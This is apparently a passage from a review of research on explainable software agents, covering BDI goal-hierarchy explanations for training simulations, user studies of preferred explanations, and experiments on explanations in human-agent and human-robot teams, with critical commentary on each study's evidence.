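The researchers tried the system on a negotiation exercise in which the student plays an army captain who must persuade a virtual doctor to move a clinic. The doctor's physical actions had stored preconditions and effects, which the researchers could import after correcting some bugs. Hundreds of Soar rules governed the doctor's reasoning, but the researchers dealt only with the rules about trust, which they linked to English paraphrases.

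This time the system could answer some "why" questions. In the sample exercise, the captain admits that an attack is coming, and the doctor ends the conversation. Asked why the negotiation failed, the doctor replies, "I no longer trusted the Captain". Further questions, which an automated tutor prompts the student to ask, reveal that the doctor's solidarity with the captain fell because the captain was committing to something the doctor did not want. The example suggests that a general explanation system can report motives once somebody has supplied them, but the researchers had to do much of that work for a single character.

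### Explaining from the outside

Taylor, Knudsen and Holt took a different approach to the missing knowledge in *Explaining Agent Behavior* (2006). They worked at Soar Technology, a company that builds simulated forces, and extended its VISTA toolkit, which displays what agents are doing. They thought Debrief was too closely tied to the agent and slowed it down, so they used a second program, an "explanation agent", to explain the first agent's behavior. It follows the first agent's execution trace and combines it with written descriptions of air combat and of the agent's design.

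The design description covers the agent's goals, their preconditions and why the developers organized them as they did. The explanation agent can use it to tell the user why the pilot is pursuing a goal, what the goal is for, and which alternatives it is not pursuing and why. Taylor and colleagues accept that this leaves the explanation "a step removed" from the pilot's internal workings. If the program differs from the description of its design, the user may learn what the developers intended instead of what the pilot did.

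They also ran a small experiment with six software testers and six engineers who had programmed such agents. Each participant read a description of a correct interception and then judged three recorded ones. In one recording, the pilot did everything right. In another it chose the wrong missile, and in the third it began the interception too early. Half of each group used a display with explanations, and the other half used a reduced display.

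Both groups did well when mistakes were visible in the pilot's flying. People with explanations described the pilot's reasoning better, gave more accurate times and distances, and detected errors more consistently. Unusually for the period, the study tested whether explanations were useful rather than whether people liked them. But only six people had the explanations, and their display also showed the pilot's goals, the mission milestones and the enemy's range and bearing, which the other display lacked. Some of the benefit may have come from this extra information.

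### Checking a later criticism

Researchers in the Netherlands later used the failings of these systems to argue for agents whose own goals and beliefs explain their behavior. In *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* (2010), Harbers, Broekens and colleagues criticized Debrief, the Full Spectrum Command system and its successor, each on different grounds. The original papers on these systems support some of this criticism.

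Their claim that Debrief works out what the pilot's beliefs must have been, without access to the actual ones, is mostly wrong, because Debrief recorded the contents of the pilot's working memory during the mission and rebuilt them afterwards. It did have to infer which of those beliefs had affected the decision. It also relied on some guesswork when it mixed two recorded situations, and when it traced a belief to an operator that was, in Johnson's words, "probably responsible" for it.

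Harbers and colleagues wrote that the Full Spectrum Command system explained only physical states such as location and health. That describes the questions about casualties and ammunition, but the other three questions concerned the platoon's task, progress and organization. A fairer criticism would be that the system gave no reasons for what the soldiers did. Harbers and colleagues also wrote that the system's successor could report motives only if the simulator represented them, and that simulators often did not. This agrees with what the successor's developers had found.

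Harbers and colleagues also say that, as far as they know, nobody had evaluated the explanations empirically. This overlooks Johnson's trials with the naval reservists, but those were informal. The Army Research Institute did evaluate Full Spectrum Command in 2003, and 60 percent of the soldiers thought the game had high training value, but the results did not cover the explanations. Core and colleagues had only planned an evaluation of the successor. None of the developers reported comparing how much trainees learned with and without the chance to question the simulated soldiers.

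## Explanations from goal hierarchies in training, 2008 to 2012

American researchers had tried to recover a simulated soldier's reasons from simulators that mostly did not store them. A group in the Netherlands avoided this problem by writing virtual characters as BDI agents, so the program that chose an action also stored the reasons for it. The group's main members were Maaike Harbers and John-Jules Meyer of Utrecht University, Karel van den Bosch of the research organization TNO and Joost Broekens of Delft University of Technology. The approach dates back at least to a 2008 workshop paper, *A Cognitive Model for the Generation and Explanation of Behavior*.

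The group worked on training games in which a trainee leads, opposes or negotiates with virtual characters. If a virtual firefighter doesn't follow the trainee's order, he may have misunderstood it or disobeyed because it was dangerous. The trainee can't tell which from the screen, but should speak more clearly in the first case and give safer orders in the second. Similarly, a firefighter searching a basement may be following an order or acting on his own initiative. If he is acting on his own, his commander may not know he is there and may give an order that puts him in danger.

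### One model for acting and explaining

Each character chose its actions using a goal hierarchy, the group's name for a goal-plan tree. In one of their examples, a firefighter's main goal is to handle an incident. The firefighter adopts the subgoal of extinguishing the fire if it believes there is a fire, and of saving a victim if it believes there is a victim. To extinguish the fire, it uses water if it is available and foam if not.

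The agent chooses an action by working down the tree from the main goal, and explains the action by working back up. A complete explanation for using foam would be "I wanted to handle the incident and I believed there was a fire, so I wanted to extinguish it, and I used foam because there was no water." The trainee needs only the last part, because they are standing in front of the burning house.

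The agent also needs a memory to explain its past actions, because it no longer believes there is a fire once the fire is out. Sado and colleagues describe the approach as keeping a log of the agent's past mental states and actions, from which an algorithm selects beliefs and goals when someone asks for an explanation. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) also proposes a log for explaining past behavior, but adds that an agent has to run its reasoning again to explain why it will not do something in the future.

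Keeping the log was difficult because the programming languages of the time did not provide one. If the agent updates its own records as part of its plans, an interruption can corrupt them. For example, the firefighter puts out a fire, sees a victim and rushes off before recording that the fire is out, so it later returns to fight the same fire. A separate logging program avoids this problem but, like the handwritten descriptions in the American systems, can become outdated when a programmer changes the agent. As a compromise, the group used a BDI language called 2APL to combine an action and its record into a single step that nothing could interrupt.

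A log can also omit part of the reason for an action. Suppose the firefighter should save victims first unless there is a danger of explosion, in which case it should put out the fire first. A 2APL programmer can put the rule about explosions above the rule about victims, because the interpreter uses the first rule that fits. The agent then behaves correctly and can report that it believed there was a danger of explosion. But it can't report that preventing an explosion takes priority over saving victims, because only the order of the rules expresses that priority. To include the priority in explanations, the programmer has to write it down somewhere the explanation program can find it.

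Another difficulty is that a true explanation can mislead the trainee when the agent has changed its plan. The firefighter may go to the house to fight the fire, notice a victim on arrival and carry the victim out. If it says that it went to the house to extinguish the fire, the trainee may conclude that it never noticed the victim.

### The candidates for an answer

The group considered five items that could explain an action, each at a fixed position in the tree. The table lists them for the firefighter's use of foam, with the added assumption that the firefighter reports to headquarters once the fire is out.

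| Candidate | The group's label | Answer to "Why did you use foam?" |
|---|---|---|
| Parent goal | G+1 | I wanted to extinguish the fire. |
| Goal above the parent | G+2 | I wanted to handle the incident. |
| Enabling belief of the action | B+1 | There was no water. |
| Enabling belief of the parent goal | B+2 | There was a fire. |
| Next goal or action | Gnext | I wanted to report to headquarters. |

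All five answers are in the tree, but some are better than others. Giving the next goal as the reason sounds absurd here, though it works for an action that prepares for another, as in "I went to the fire truck to get an explosion meter".

Harbers and colleagues expected the best candidate explanation to depend on the action's type, meaning its relation to its parent goal. They used the types `all`, `seq` and `one` introduced earlier, and added `if` for a subgoal that the agent needs to achieve only when it holds certain beliefs. Using foam is a `one` action because the agent uses either foam or water. They also expected people to find beliefs and goals suitable as explanations, and to prefer short explanations that included only some of them. They used three studies to examine these expectations.

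### Navy instructors

In *A Study into Preferred Explanations of Virtual Agent Behavior*, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2009) asked eight Royal Netherlands Navy instructors which explanations would help their trainees. The instructors taught firefighting on board ships. Each played a scenario of about 20 minutes as the Officer of the Watch, who takes command when there is a fire. BDI agents controlled three of the other characters.

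The instructors then received a list of 12 actions that characters had taken. They first explained each action in their own words, in a way they thought would increase a trainee's understanding. Afterwards they chose the most useful of four ready-made explanations for each action.

They wrote 88 explanations, of which 62 contained one element and 26 contained two. The researchers could classify every element as a belief or a goal, and counted 52 beliefs and 62 goals. These results support the expectation that explanations should be short. They give weaker support to the idea that people naturally explain agents by beliefs and goals, because the researchers did the classifying and acknowledge that other classifications may also have worked.

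The ready-made explanations gave these results:

| Action type | Enabling belief | Parent goal | Goal above the parent | Parent's enabling belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `all` (3 actions) | 13% | 33% | 50% | 4% |
| `seq` (9 actions) | 28% | 51% | 21% | 0% |

The instructors preferred goals for both types of action, but the strength of this preference seems to have depended on how the researchers asked. In their own explanations, the instructors used almost as many beliefs as goals. When they had to choose one item from a list, they chose a belief only about a quarter of the time. They may have used beliefs mostly to supplement a goal, or the tree may not have included the beliefs they would have mentioned.

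They also disagreed with one another. At least three quarters chose the same explanation for five of the actions, but for one action, fewer than half agreed on any single explanation.

### Novices and a house fire

In *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer questioned 20 people who knew nothing about the task, because novices can say what helps them, while instructors have to imagine what a trainee would find useful. Instead of playing a game, the participants read about a house fire and then saw 16 actions by the leading firefighter, again with four explanations each. The next goal replaced the parent goal's enabling belief as one of the options. The researchers did not ask participants for explanations in their own words, since novices could hardly explain a firefighter's decisions.

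| Action type | Enabling belief | Parent goal | Goal above the parent | Next goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if` (3 actions) | 97% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| `one` (4 actions) | 85% | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| `all` (5 actions) | 50% | 25% | 16% | 9% |
| `seq` (4 actions) | 34% | 43% | 14% | 10% |

The result for `if` actions is the clearest in the three studies. Twenty people each chose explanations for three actions, and about 58 of the 60 choices (97%) were for the belief. This result is also the least surprising, because an agent performs an `if` action only when it holds a particular belief, and a newcomer lacks that belief. A newcomer can guess that a firefighter wants to put out a fire, but not what he has just noticed about the building.

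The same reasoning applies to `one` actions. "There was no water" explains why the agent used foam, whereas "I wanted to extinguish the fire" would explain using water just as well as using foam.

For `seq` actions, the novices slightly preferred the parent goal. A step in a fixed procedure often has no interesting condition, because the agent takes it when the previous step is finished.

### Cooks and pancakes

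In the third study, *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues used an everyday task. They wrote an agent that makes pancakes and recruited 30 people who knew how to make them. The participants first explained 11 of the agent's actions as they would to a student cook. They then rated ready-made explanations for naturalness and usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. One group of ten rated explanations based on parent goals, another rated those based on enabling beliefs, and the third rated those based on next goals. Finally, everyone saw the agent's tree and marked the beliefs and goals they would use in their own explanations.

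These are the average ratings for usefulness, leaving out one action that the researchers excluded:

| Action type | Enabling belief | Parent goal | Next goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| `all` (3 actions) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| `one` (3 actions) | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| `seq` (4 actions) | 2.8 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

No average score is higher than 3.4. Harbers and colleagues say that the best scores for the three action types are not low, since all are above "the average of 2.5", but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5 is 3. The best candidate was therefore slightly above the middle for `all` actions, in the middle for `one` actions and slightly below it for `seq` actions. Participants in the two firefighting studies may have been equally lukewarm, but they only chose the best of four explanations, so they could not indicate that they found all four mediocre.

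The ready-made explanations had only one item each, and the participants' own choices suggest that this was too few. Participants marked 1.7 items per action on average, or 1.5 without one person who marked far more than the others, and they often combined a belief with a goal. Broekens and colleagues concluded that every action seemed to need at least one item besides its parent goal.

### Why some groups preferred goals

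The instructors and the cooks tended to favor explanations that cite goals, while the novices tended to favor ones that cite beliefs. Harbers and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the task explains the difference. If beliefs are harder to guess than goals, as Malle's work suggests, a newcomer should learn more from explanations that cite beliefs. Experts may favor goals because they don't realize how easily a trainee can guess them, or because they think more about the overall purpose of an action.

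This is plausible, but the comparison between instructors and novices is weaker than it looks because the two groups judged different types of action. Seven of the novices' 16 actions were `one` or `if` actions, for which they overwhelmingly chose beliefs, and the instructors judged none of either type. Over all their actions, the novices chose beliefs about 64% of the time, compared with about 25% for the instructors. On the `all` and `seq` actions, which both groups judged, the novices' figure falls to about 43%, so more than half of the gap comes from the selection of actions.

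The remaining gap was much larger for `all` actions than for `seq` actions. For `all` actions, 50% of novices' choices and 17% of instructors' choices were beliefs, compared with 34% and 28% for `seq` actions. But the instructors judged only three `all` actions, for a total of 24 choices, and those actions came from a different kind of fire from the one the novices read about.

The pancake study gives some support to the familiarity theory on `one` actions. Novices strongly preferred beliefs for these, while cooks gave beliefs a lower average rating than parent goals. However, each group of ten rated only one kind of explanation, so no cook compared a belief with a goal. The task may also matter, because a belief such as "there is no water" is informative during a fire, whereas a belief about what is on the kitchen counter may be too obvious to mention.

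The groups also had different people in mind. The novices chose what would help themselves, while the instructors chose for their trainees and the cooks first practiced by explaining the recipe to an imaginary student. If the instructors misjudged what beginners need, designers should follow the novices' preferences. But the instructors had teaching experience and may have known better than the novices what beginners should learn.

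None of the three studies gave experts and novices the same actions, explanations and questions, so they can't separate the effect of familiarity from these other differences or establish that experts want explanations that cite goals and novices want ones that cite beliefs. They better support the claim that the type of action matters, especially when the agent acts only under a certain condition or chooses between alternatives.

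### The guidelines

From these results, Harbers and colleagues derived a default explanation and two exceptions:

| Action | What the explanation should contain |
|---|---|
| Default | The enabling belief and the parent goal |
| `all` action whose parent goal is a step in a sequence | The enabling belief, the parent goal and the next goal |
| `one` action | The enabling belief and the goal above the parent |

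The default of giving a belief and a parent goal together is a sensible compromise, since both did well and people often combined them. But each ready-made explanation in the three studies contained only one item, so nobody rated the combination that the researchers recommended most.

The exception for `all` actions comes from the pancake study, where next goals scored 3.4 and parent goals 3.2. The difference is small and is based on two groups of ten people and three actions. In the novice study, participants chose the next goal for `all` actions only 9% of the time, although the parent goals of those actions may not have been steps in a sequence.

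The exception for `one` actions relies on an argument about how programmers draw goal trees. Suppose the agent wants to buy ingredients and has to take money and then get to the shop by cycling or driving. Each goal can have only one type, so the programmer must insert the goal "go to the shop" above the two ways of getting there. The default explanation would then include "I cycled to the shop because I wanted to go to the shop". Moving up one level gives the more useful "because I wanted to buy ingredients".

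This works for the shop but not for the foam, where the parent goal, to extinguish the fire, is informative and the goal above it, to handle the incident, is vaguer. The participants' choices do not support the exception either. Novices chose the goal above the parent for 8% of `one` actions, no more often than the parent itself, and the pancake study did not include that goal as an option. Whether to move up seems to depend on whether the parent goal adds information beyond the action, which the action's type doesn't determine.

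To address the same problem, Broekens and colleagues proposed that programmers give each choice a meaningful parent goal or include more items in the explanation. They also suggested that when an action begins a new phase of a task, the agent should give the action's parent goal and the belief that led it to adopt that goal. The navy instructors had almost never chosen that kind of belief, but they could choose only one item, and such a belief may be more useful alongside another item than alone.

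All of these rules depend on a well-designed tree. Harbers and colleagues advise programmers to choose goals and beliefs that are meaningful to the user and to arrange them carefully, because agents with the same behavior can give different explanations depending on how their trees are designed.

### Five meanings of "why"

Another reason for the mixed results may be that "why did you do that?" is several questions in one. In a paper from 2011, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior*, divided it into five. Their example is a person who phones a friend:

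- **What goal did you try to achieve?** I wanted to wish him a happy birthday.
- **Why did you want to achieve it?** He appreciates phone calls on his birthday.
- **Why does this action achieve it?** Calling people lets you talk to them.
- **Why did you do it then?** Today is his birthday.
- **Why did you do this and not something else?** I had no time to visit, and a call is more personal than an email.

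The candidate explanations from the goal tree answer some of these questions better than others. A parent goal identifies what the agent was trying to achieve, and the goal above it can explain why. An enabling belief usually explains why the agent acted when it did or why it did not do something else. This may be why novices chose beliefs for `if` and `one` actions, where the timing or the alternative is puzzling. The questionnaire asked only which explanation was most useful, so two people who chose differently may have been answering different questions.

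None of the candidates reliably explains why the action achieves the goal. That explanation requires general knowledge, such as the fact that foam can smother a fire, and an agent can act on such knowledge even if its tree doesn't contain it. A novice learning the task might need this explanation most, though an expert wouldn't ask for it.

The same question can also have different kinds of answers. A person who is asked why she left a note on a colleague's desk may say that she put it there so he would find it, or that she wanted to remind him of something. Harbers and colleagues call the first a physical explanation and the second a social one. They recommend that developers decide, before building an agent, which questions it should answer and in which terms.

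### Explanations that mention other minds

Harbers and colleagues found that when an action had important consequences for other characters, the navy instructors wanted the explanation to include those characters' perspectives. To give such an explanation, an agent needs a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others.

In one of the group's examples, a trainee hears an alarm about a serious incident and takes some time to choose a strategy. The virtual colleagues notice the slow response, conclude that the trainee thinks the incident is minor, and prepare slowly themselves. If the trainee asks one of them why, it can reply that it believed the trainee did not consider the incident serious. The trainee learns how the delay looked to others. The colleague's belief was wrong, but its explanation is faithful because it acted on that belief.

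Sado and colleagues also point out that when agents reveal their actual mental states, trainees may discover that their assumptions about those states were false. For instance, a trainee who thought everyone knew about the victim in the basement might find out that nobody did.

*Modeling agents with a theory of mind* (Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, 2009) compared two ways of giving an agent this ability, each based on a psychological theory. According to "theory-theory", people understand others by applying general rules about how minds work. An agent based on this theory might have a rule that somebody who responds slowly to an alarm probably thinks it is minor. According to "simulation theory", people put themselves in the other person's position and work out what they themselves would do. An agent based on this theory applies its own decision-making to the beliefs and goals it attributes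 to someone else.

The researchers tried both approaches in a case study and preferred simulation. One likely advantage of simulation is that the programmer can reuse the agent's own plans instead of writing a second set of rules about others. The disadvantage is that the agent may misjudge people who don't reason as it does. In a training game, that could easily include the trainee, who is still learning to make decisions like an expert.

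### Understanding the agent and learning the skill

The group also tested explanations in a game that teaches negotiation. The trainee plays an employer discussing terms of employment with a virtual future employee. The lesson addresses a common mistake at the start of a negotiation, which is to ask what the other side wants but not why. An employer who learns that the employee wants a high salary to pay a mortgage might find a different solution, such as a lower monthly salary with a yearly bonus.

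When the virtual employee proposes a 40-hour week, it can explain that it wants to work no more than that because it needs time to prepare for a trip around the world. The group had to redesign the agent's goals to get explanations like this, since the first version referred only to stages of the negotiation. Trainees also learn from the new explanation what they should have asked about.

In a validation study, participants said that the explanations increased their understanding of the agent's motives. This is believable, since hearing about the trip gave them information they could not see in the proposal. But this is their opinion of their own understanding, and the game is supposed to teach a skill they can use with other people. A trainee who understands why this employee wants a 40-hour week may still forget to ask the next employee about their reasons.

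Broekens, Harbers and colleagues (2012) measured learning in a separate experiment, reported in *Virtual reality negotiation training increases negotiation knowledge and skill*. They divided 42 people into a control group, a group that trained once and a group that trained repeatedly, then tested their knowledge of negotiation, the value of their final bids and their conversation skills. They found that training improved knowledge and skill. Because the groups differed in how much they trained, the experiment cannot separate the effect of explanations from the effect of practice.

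To find out whether explanations help people learn, researchers would have to give two groups the same training, show explanations to only one, and then test both in a new negotiation. Harbers and colleagues proposed a similar study in 2010, comparing how well trainees understood a scenario with and without explanations. *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) later compared people with and without explanations, but in teamwork instead of training. In its experiment, a game about delivering colored blocks, explanations improved the players' experience but did not always improve the team's performance.

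## Explanations in human-agent teams since 2011

Members of a human-agent team usually can't stop to think about an agent's explanation, whereas a trainee questioning a virtual firefighter can pause the game. The team's work continues while the agent explains itself, so people have to act on the explanation at once, often while depending on the agent for part of their own job. An explanation that comes too late is useless to them, and a long one can slow the whole team down.

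Harbers and colleagues expected explanations to help a team in two ways. If people know what an agent is trying to do, they can predict its next actions and adapt their own plans. Understanding its reasons should also make them trust it more, and so make them more willing to act on the information it sends. The second benefit depends on the agent deserving the trust.

### A game of colored blocks

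Harbers and colleagues tested this in Blocks World for Teams, a computer game in which a person and an agent deliver six colored blocks in a set order as fast as they can. The players can't see each other, can see only the blocks in the room they are in, and can't be in the same room at the same time. Unless they tell each other what they have found and what they are doing, both may search the same room or fetch the same block.

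The agent used the BDI model and was written in the GOAL language. If it knew where to find a block that the team needed, it adopted the goal of delivering that block. Otherwise, it adopted the goal of checking the next room that nobody had checked or was checking. It explained an action by adding the goal to its message, so "I am going to Room C2" became "I am going to Room C2 to deliver a light green block".

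Sixteen people each played one game with explanations and one without, in varying order. The agent reported its observations and actions equally often in both games, so the only difference was the added goal.

| Measure | With explanations | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to finish | 596 seconds | 593 seconds | 0.95 |
| "I had a good idea of what the agent was doing" | 6.1 out of 7 | 5.1 | 0.030 |
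| "I understood the reasons behind the agent's behavior" | 5.9 | 5.7 | 0.65 |
| "We were effectively performing the task as a team" | 5.7 | 5.1 | 0.41 |

The explanations did not make the teams faster, but players felt they had a better idea of what the agent was doing. Fifteen of the 16 thought the agent with explanations gave the right amount of information, while ten thought the agent without them gave too little. Players' ratings of how well they understood the agent's reasons hardly changed, even though the explanations stated those reasons. Players may have taken "to deliver a light green block" more as a fuller description of the action than as a reason for it.

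Harbers and colleagues also compared the players' ratings with the team's actual performance and found three significant negative correlations. Two were in games with explanations, for ratings of the agent (−0.50) and the team (−0.55), and one was in games without explanations, for players' ratings of themselves (−0.49). Harbers and colleagues found this surprising because it suggests that people judged performance badly. But they measured performance in seconds, where a lower number is better, and they do not say whether they reversed the scale. If they did not, players tended to give higher ratings in faster games, as they would if they judged performance well.

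### Why the explanations saved no time

Harbers and colleagues tested 16 people, whose individual times varied widely (the standard deviations were 118 seconds with explanations and 81 without), so the study could easily have missed a difference of half a minute. They doubted that more players would have changed the result, because the average times were so close.

They offer five possible reasons for the result. The most convincing is that the task was too simple, since players could usually work out the agent's reasons from its actions. The ratings support this because even without explanations, players put their understanding of those reasons at 5.7 out of 7, which left little room for improvement.

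Several players also said they had treated the agent as cooperative unless they found out otherwise. Because it was cooperative, their expectations were right from the start. Harbers and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with a less capable agent, such as a colorblind one, to see whether explanations help people discover its limits.

Alternatively, players may have lost time reading the explanations and gained it back through better coordination. The two effects would have had to cancel out almost exactly, and the experiment did not measure reading time. Some players were also lucky in finding blocks, and others confused yellow with light green. These differences could have hidden a benefit from the explanations, but they are not evidence of one.

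Finally, the agent explained its actions only by its goals. Novices in the earlier firefighting study mostly chose beliefs to explain actions for which the agent had an alternative, and a teammate might learn more from a belief such as "because you are already checking Room B2". The experiment didn't measure trust or how well players predicted the agent, so we can't tell which of the two expected benefits failed to appear.

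### Watching delivery drones

An operator who oversees ten drones may receive ten explanations at once. In *Towards Explainability for a Civilian UAV Fleet Management using an Agent-based Approach*, Mualla, Najjar and colleagues (2019) proposed BDI drones that send their explanations to an assistant agent. The assistant passes only the most important ones to the operator, who can still look up the rest.

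The following year, Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, in *Human-agent Explainability*, showed 27 students a simulation of drones delivering packages and handling problems such as low batteries. The paper does not describe the drones as BDI agents. Eleven students saw no explanations, eight saw all of them, and eight saw only those above a priority threshold. Students who saw explanations rated their understanding at a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for those who saw none.

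The evidence for filtering is weaker. In the last scene, which had ten drones, students who saw every explanation agreed more strongly that there was too much detail than students who saw filtered explanations (a median of 3.5 against 2.5). Mualla and colleagues take this as proof that filtering improves understanding in such scenes, but people can find a display too detailed and still understand it. The students with unfiltered explanations agreed slightly more that one viewing had been enough to understand the simulation, though this difference was not quite significant.

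Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues (2021), in *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI*, later built a version with BDI drones and a filter that adapts to the situation. A drone produces an explanation when its beliefs or intentions change by more than a set amount. The assistant agent collects the explanations, resolves conflicts between them and adds facts that a single drone could not know. If there are more explanations than the designers think a person can handle, the assistant agent shortens them, discards some, or does both, depending on how large the excess is.

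In a comparison of the adaptive filter with a fixed one, 90 people watched videos online and filled in a questionnaire about their understanding and trust. The busiest video contained nine unexpected events in 95 seconds. As in the earlier study, participants had no packages to deliver and no decisions to make. They could read every message without falling behind on work of their own, so designers cannot learn from either experiment how much explanation a busy operator could use.

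### Explaining always, on request or never

In *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021) had 60 participants each watch the camera feed of a robot searching a partly collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. The participants marked victims and structural changes on a paper map. The robot was controlled by a trained researcher, who sent scripted messages from the other side of a wall, so it was not a BDI agent.

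Blocked paths and unexpected openings in the building made the robot leave its planned route. It always explained these changes to one group without being asked, and explained them to a second group only on request. A third group also had to ask for explanations, but first practiced asking the robot questions. The researchers added this practice because most people in a pilot study had not asked for anything. The robot gave the last group no explanations and apologized when asked for one.

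These strategies made no significant difference to the share of victims that participants marked correctly (p = 0.728), the accuracy of their maps (p = 0.136), their workload or their trust. The group that always received explanations drew more accurate maps than the group that had practiced asking questions, but its maps were no more accurate than those of the group that never received explanations. Practice led people to ask more questions, but mostly about the robot's location and progress rather than its reasons.

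Chiou and colleagues still recommend that robots volunteer explanations and answer further questions. They rely partly on a statistical model in which a moderate number of explanations went with better performance. This is only a correlation, and they counted answers to "why" questions but not explanations the robot volunteered. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) found that household users want explanations after surprises. They cite Chiou and colleagues' experiment as evidence that well-timed explanations improve team performance, but the comparison between the groups does not support that.

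The camera feed may account for the result. Participants could often see the debris that had blocked the robot, so they did not need the robot to tell them about it.

### Telling a teammate what or why

A robot can tell its teammate what it is doing without saying why. To separate the effects of stating actions and explaining them, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) had 72 people work with a simulated robot, RescueBot, in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*. The researchers do not describe this rule-based robot as a BDI agent, but its explanations cited its goals, knowledge and limitations.

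Each team had ten minutes to find eight victims and deliver them in a fixed order. A silent version of the robot spoke only when it needed help. Another version reported its actions, such as moving to an area to search for a victim. A third added reasons, such as "because it is the closest unsearched area". An adaptive version gave most reasons only once. In the last five minutes, it sent only the most important messages.

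Everyone played one game in which they and the robot had separate victims to rescue and another in which they shared all eight. In the shared game, the robot also needed help to carry critically injured adults and to tell boys from girls. The researchers paused each game twice to ask what the robot had found, where it was and what it was doing. Participants answered this share of the questions correctly:

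| RescueBot's messages | Separate victims | Shared victims |
|---|---|---|
| Silent except for requests for help | 18% | 56% |
| Actions only | 42% | 59% |
| Actions and reasons, adapted to the situation | 44% | 69% |
| Actions and reasons throughout | 47% | 71% |

The questions differed between the two games, so the columns are not directly comparable. In the game with separate victims, all three talking robots did better than the silent one, and giving reasons added little. In the game with shared victims, only the robot that gave reasons throughout did significantly better than the silent one. The adaptive robot did almost as well as the robot that gave reasons throughout, which suggests that a robot may not need to repeat a reason its teammate has already heard.

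People who found victims also left more of them for the robot to rescue when it gave reasons than when it was silent. They trusted all the talking robots more than the silent one, but giving reasons did not increase their trust further.

None of this produced a significant difference in team performance, which Verhagen and colleagues scored from the time left, the number of victims rescued and the order of delivery. People who knew more about the robot tended to be in better teams. In the shared game, each extra percentage point on the questions about the robot was associated with 0.27 more points on the 100-point performance scale. People with the explaining robot scored 15 percentage points higher on the questions than people with the silent one. If knowledge caused the improvement in performance, that difference would add about four points, probably too few to detect with 18 people in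 each group.

Explanations may matter more when a robot refuses a request. In *When Robots Say No* (Hunt, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game in which a robot teammate declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over time when the robot had explained. Measuring trust only just after the refusal would have missed this difference. The abstract does not identify the robot as a BDI agent.

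### Operators in hazardous places

Operators of real robots also have trouble understanding them. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) describes 16 missions in which a team of robots searched for objects and mannequins representing survivors. Operators trusted the robots more after watching them work autonomously, but did not always understand their behavior, even when the robots performed well. The study compared missions with and without human control and did not test explanations, though its findings show a need for them.

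*Analysing Explanation-Related Interactions in Collaborative Perception-Cognition-Communication-Action* (Roig Vilamala, Furby and colleagues, 2024) examines what teammates want explained, using messages between people working together in a simulated emergency. In most of the explanation-related messages, people asked for clarification of a decision or action. People may question a robot less readily, however, since most participants in Chiou's pilot study asked their robot nothing.

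Recent proposals would adjust explanations to the pressure on the operator. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) suggests giving short spoken alerts during an emergency and more detail once the situation is stable. It also suggests giving more detail to users who trust the system more, which is debatable because users who doubt the system may need the detail more.

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell propose a design for robots in places such as nuclear sites in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, a manuscript dated October 2022. A BDI agent makes the robot's high-level decisions, and a component called the Explainer answers questions about them. Both receive all information from the sensors, so that the Explainer has a record of what the agent sensed, what it came to believe and which plan it chose as a result. Machine learning handles only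 narrower jobs, such as recognizing objects in images.

Their example is a wheeled robot that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. It is on its way to one checkpoint when it detects an obstacle and goes to another instead. If the operator asks why, the Explainer can cite the belief that there was an obstacle and the rule against collisions. The belief could be wrong, so they suggest also showing the operator the camera image.

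A safety inspector could ask why the robot can't go to a checkpoint that is too close to a storage drum. The Explainer would have the agent consider the instruction without carrying it out, then report the rule that blocked the move. Inspectors could then test whether the agent obeys safety rules before anyone connects it to a real robot, but programmers would first have to modify the agent so that the Explainer could start the agent's reasoning.

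In an emergency, the Explainer might give a shorter answer to save the operator time. Luckcuck and colleagues had not built the system when they described it, and they do not specify which details the shorter answer should omit. They recommend deciding this with the operators and regulators who would depend on the answers.

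## Explaining choices to ordinary users, from 2017

From about 2017, several research groups studied which explanations are preferred by ordinary users, such as a child using a diabetes app or someone whose phone has just bought them a bus ticket. These users don't know how the agent works, whereas operators and inspectors at a nuclear site usually know something about their robots. The groups relied on the assumption, mostly taken for granted in earlier work, that people explain a robot's behavior in the same terms as a person's.

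### Robots and folk psychology

*Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) tested this assumption with 90 university students. Each student saw pictures and one-line descriptions of eight kitchen scenes, in which "Ellis" did things such as mop the floor, burn a cake or lie about having cooked the dinner. Ellis was a person for 47 students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. On a seven-point scale, the students rated how intentional each behavior was. They also rated how plausible they found seven kinds of cause, including a conscious goal, a temporary state and a personality trait.

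The average rating for intentionality was almost the same for the person (4.14) and the robot (4.16). Seven causes and eight behaviors give 56 plausibility ratings to compare (58 according to the paper), and only 12 differed significantly between person and robot. Nine of the 12 concerned goals or personality traits. Students found a personality trait less plausible as a cause when Ellis was a robot, but they found a goal more plausible when the robot did something bad. For the burned cake, they rated a goal 2.3 for the robot and 1.4 for the person. Thellman and colleagues suggest that people may see robots as more inclined to act badly. People may also assume that a machine only does what it was programmed to do.

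This is good evidence about goals, but the list of causes did not include beliefs. A 2019 study by Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle examined how people themselves explain robot behavior. Thellman and de Graaf cite it in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* as evidence that people spontaneously use the same folk-psychological tools for robots as for humans. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) found that most explanations referred to mental capacities such as perception, desire and thinking, and that such explanations were more common for robots that looked more human.

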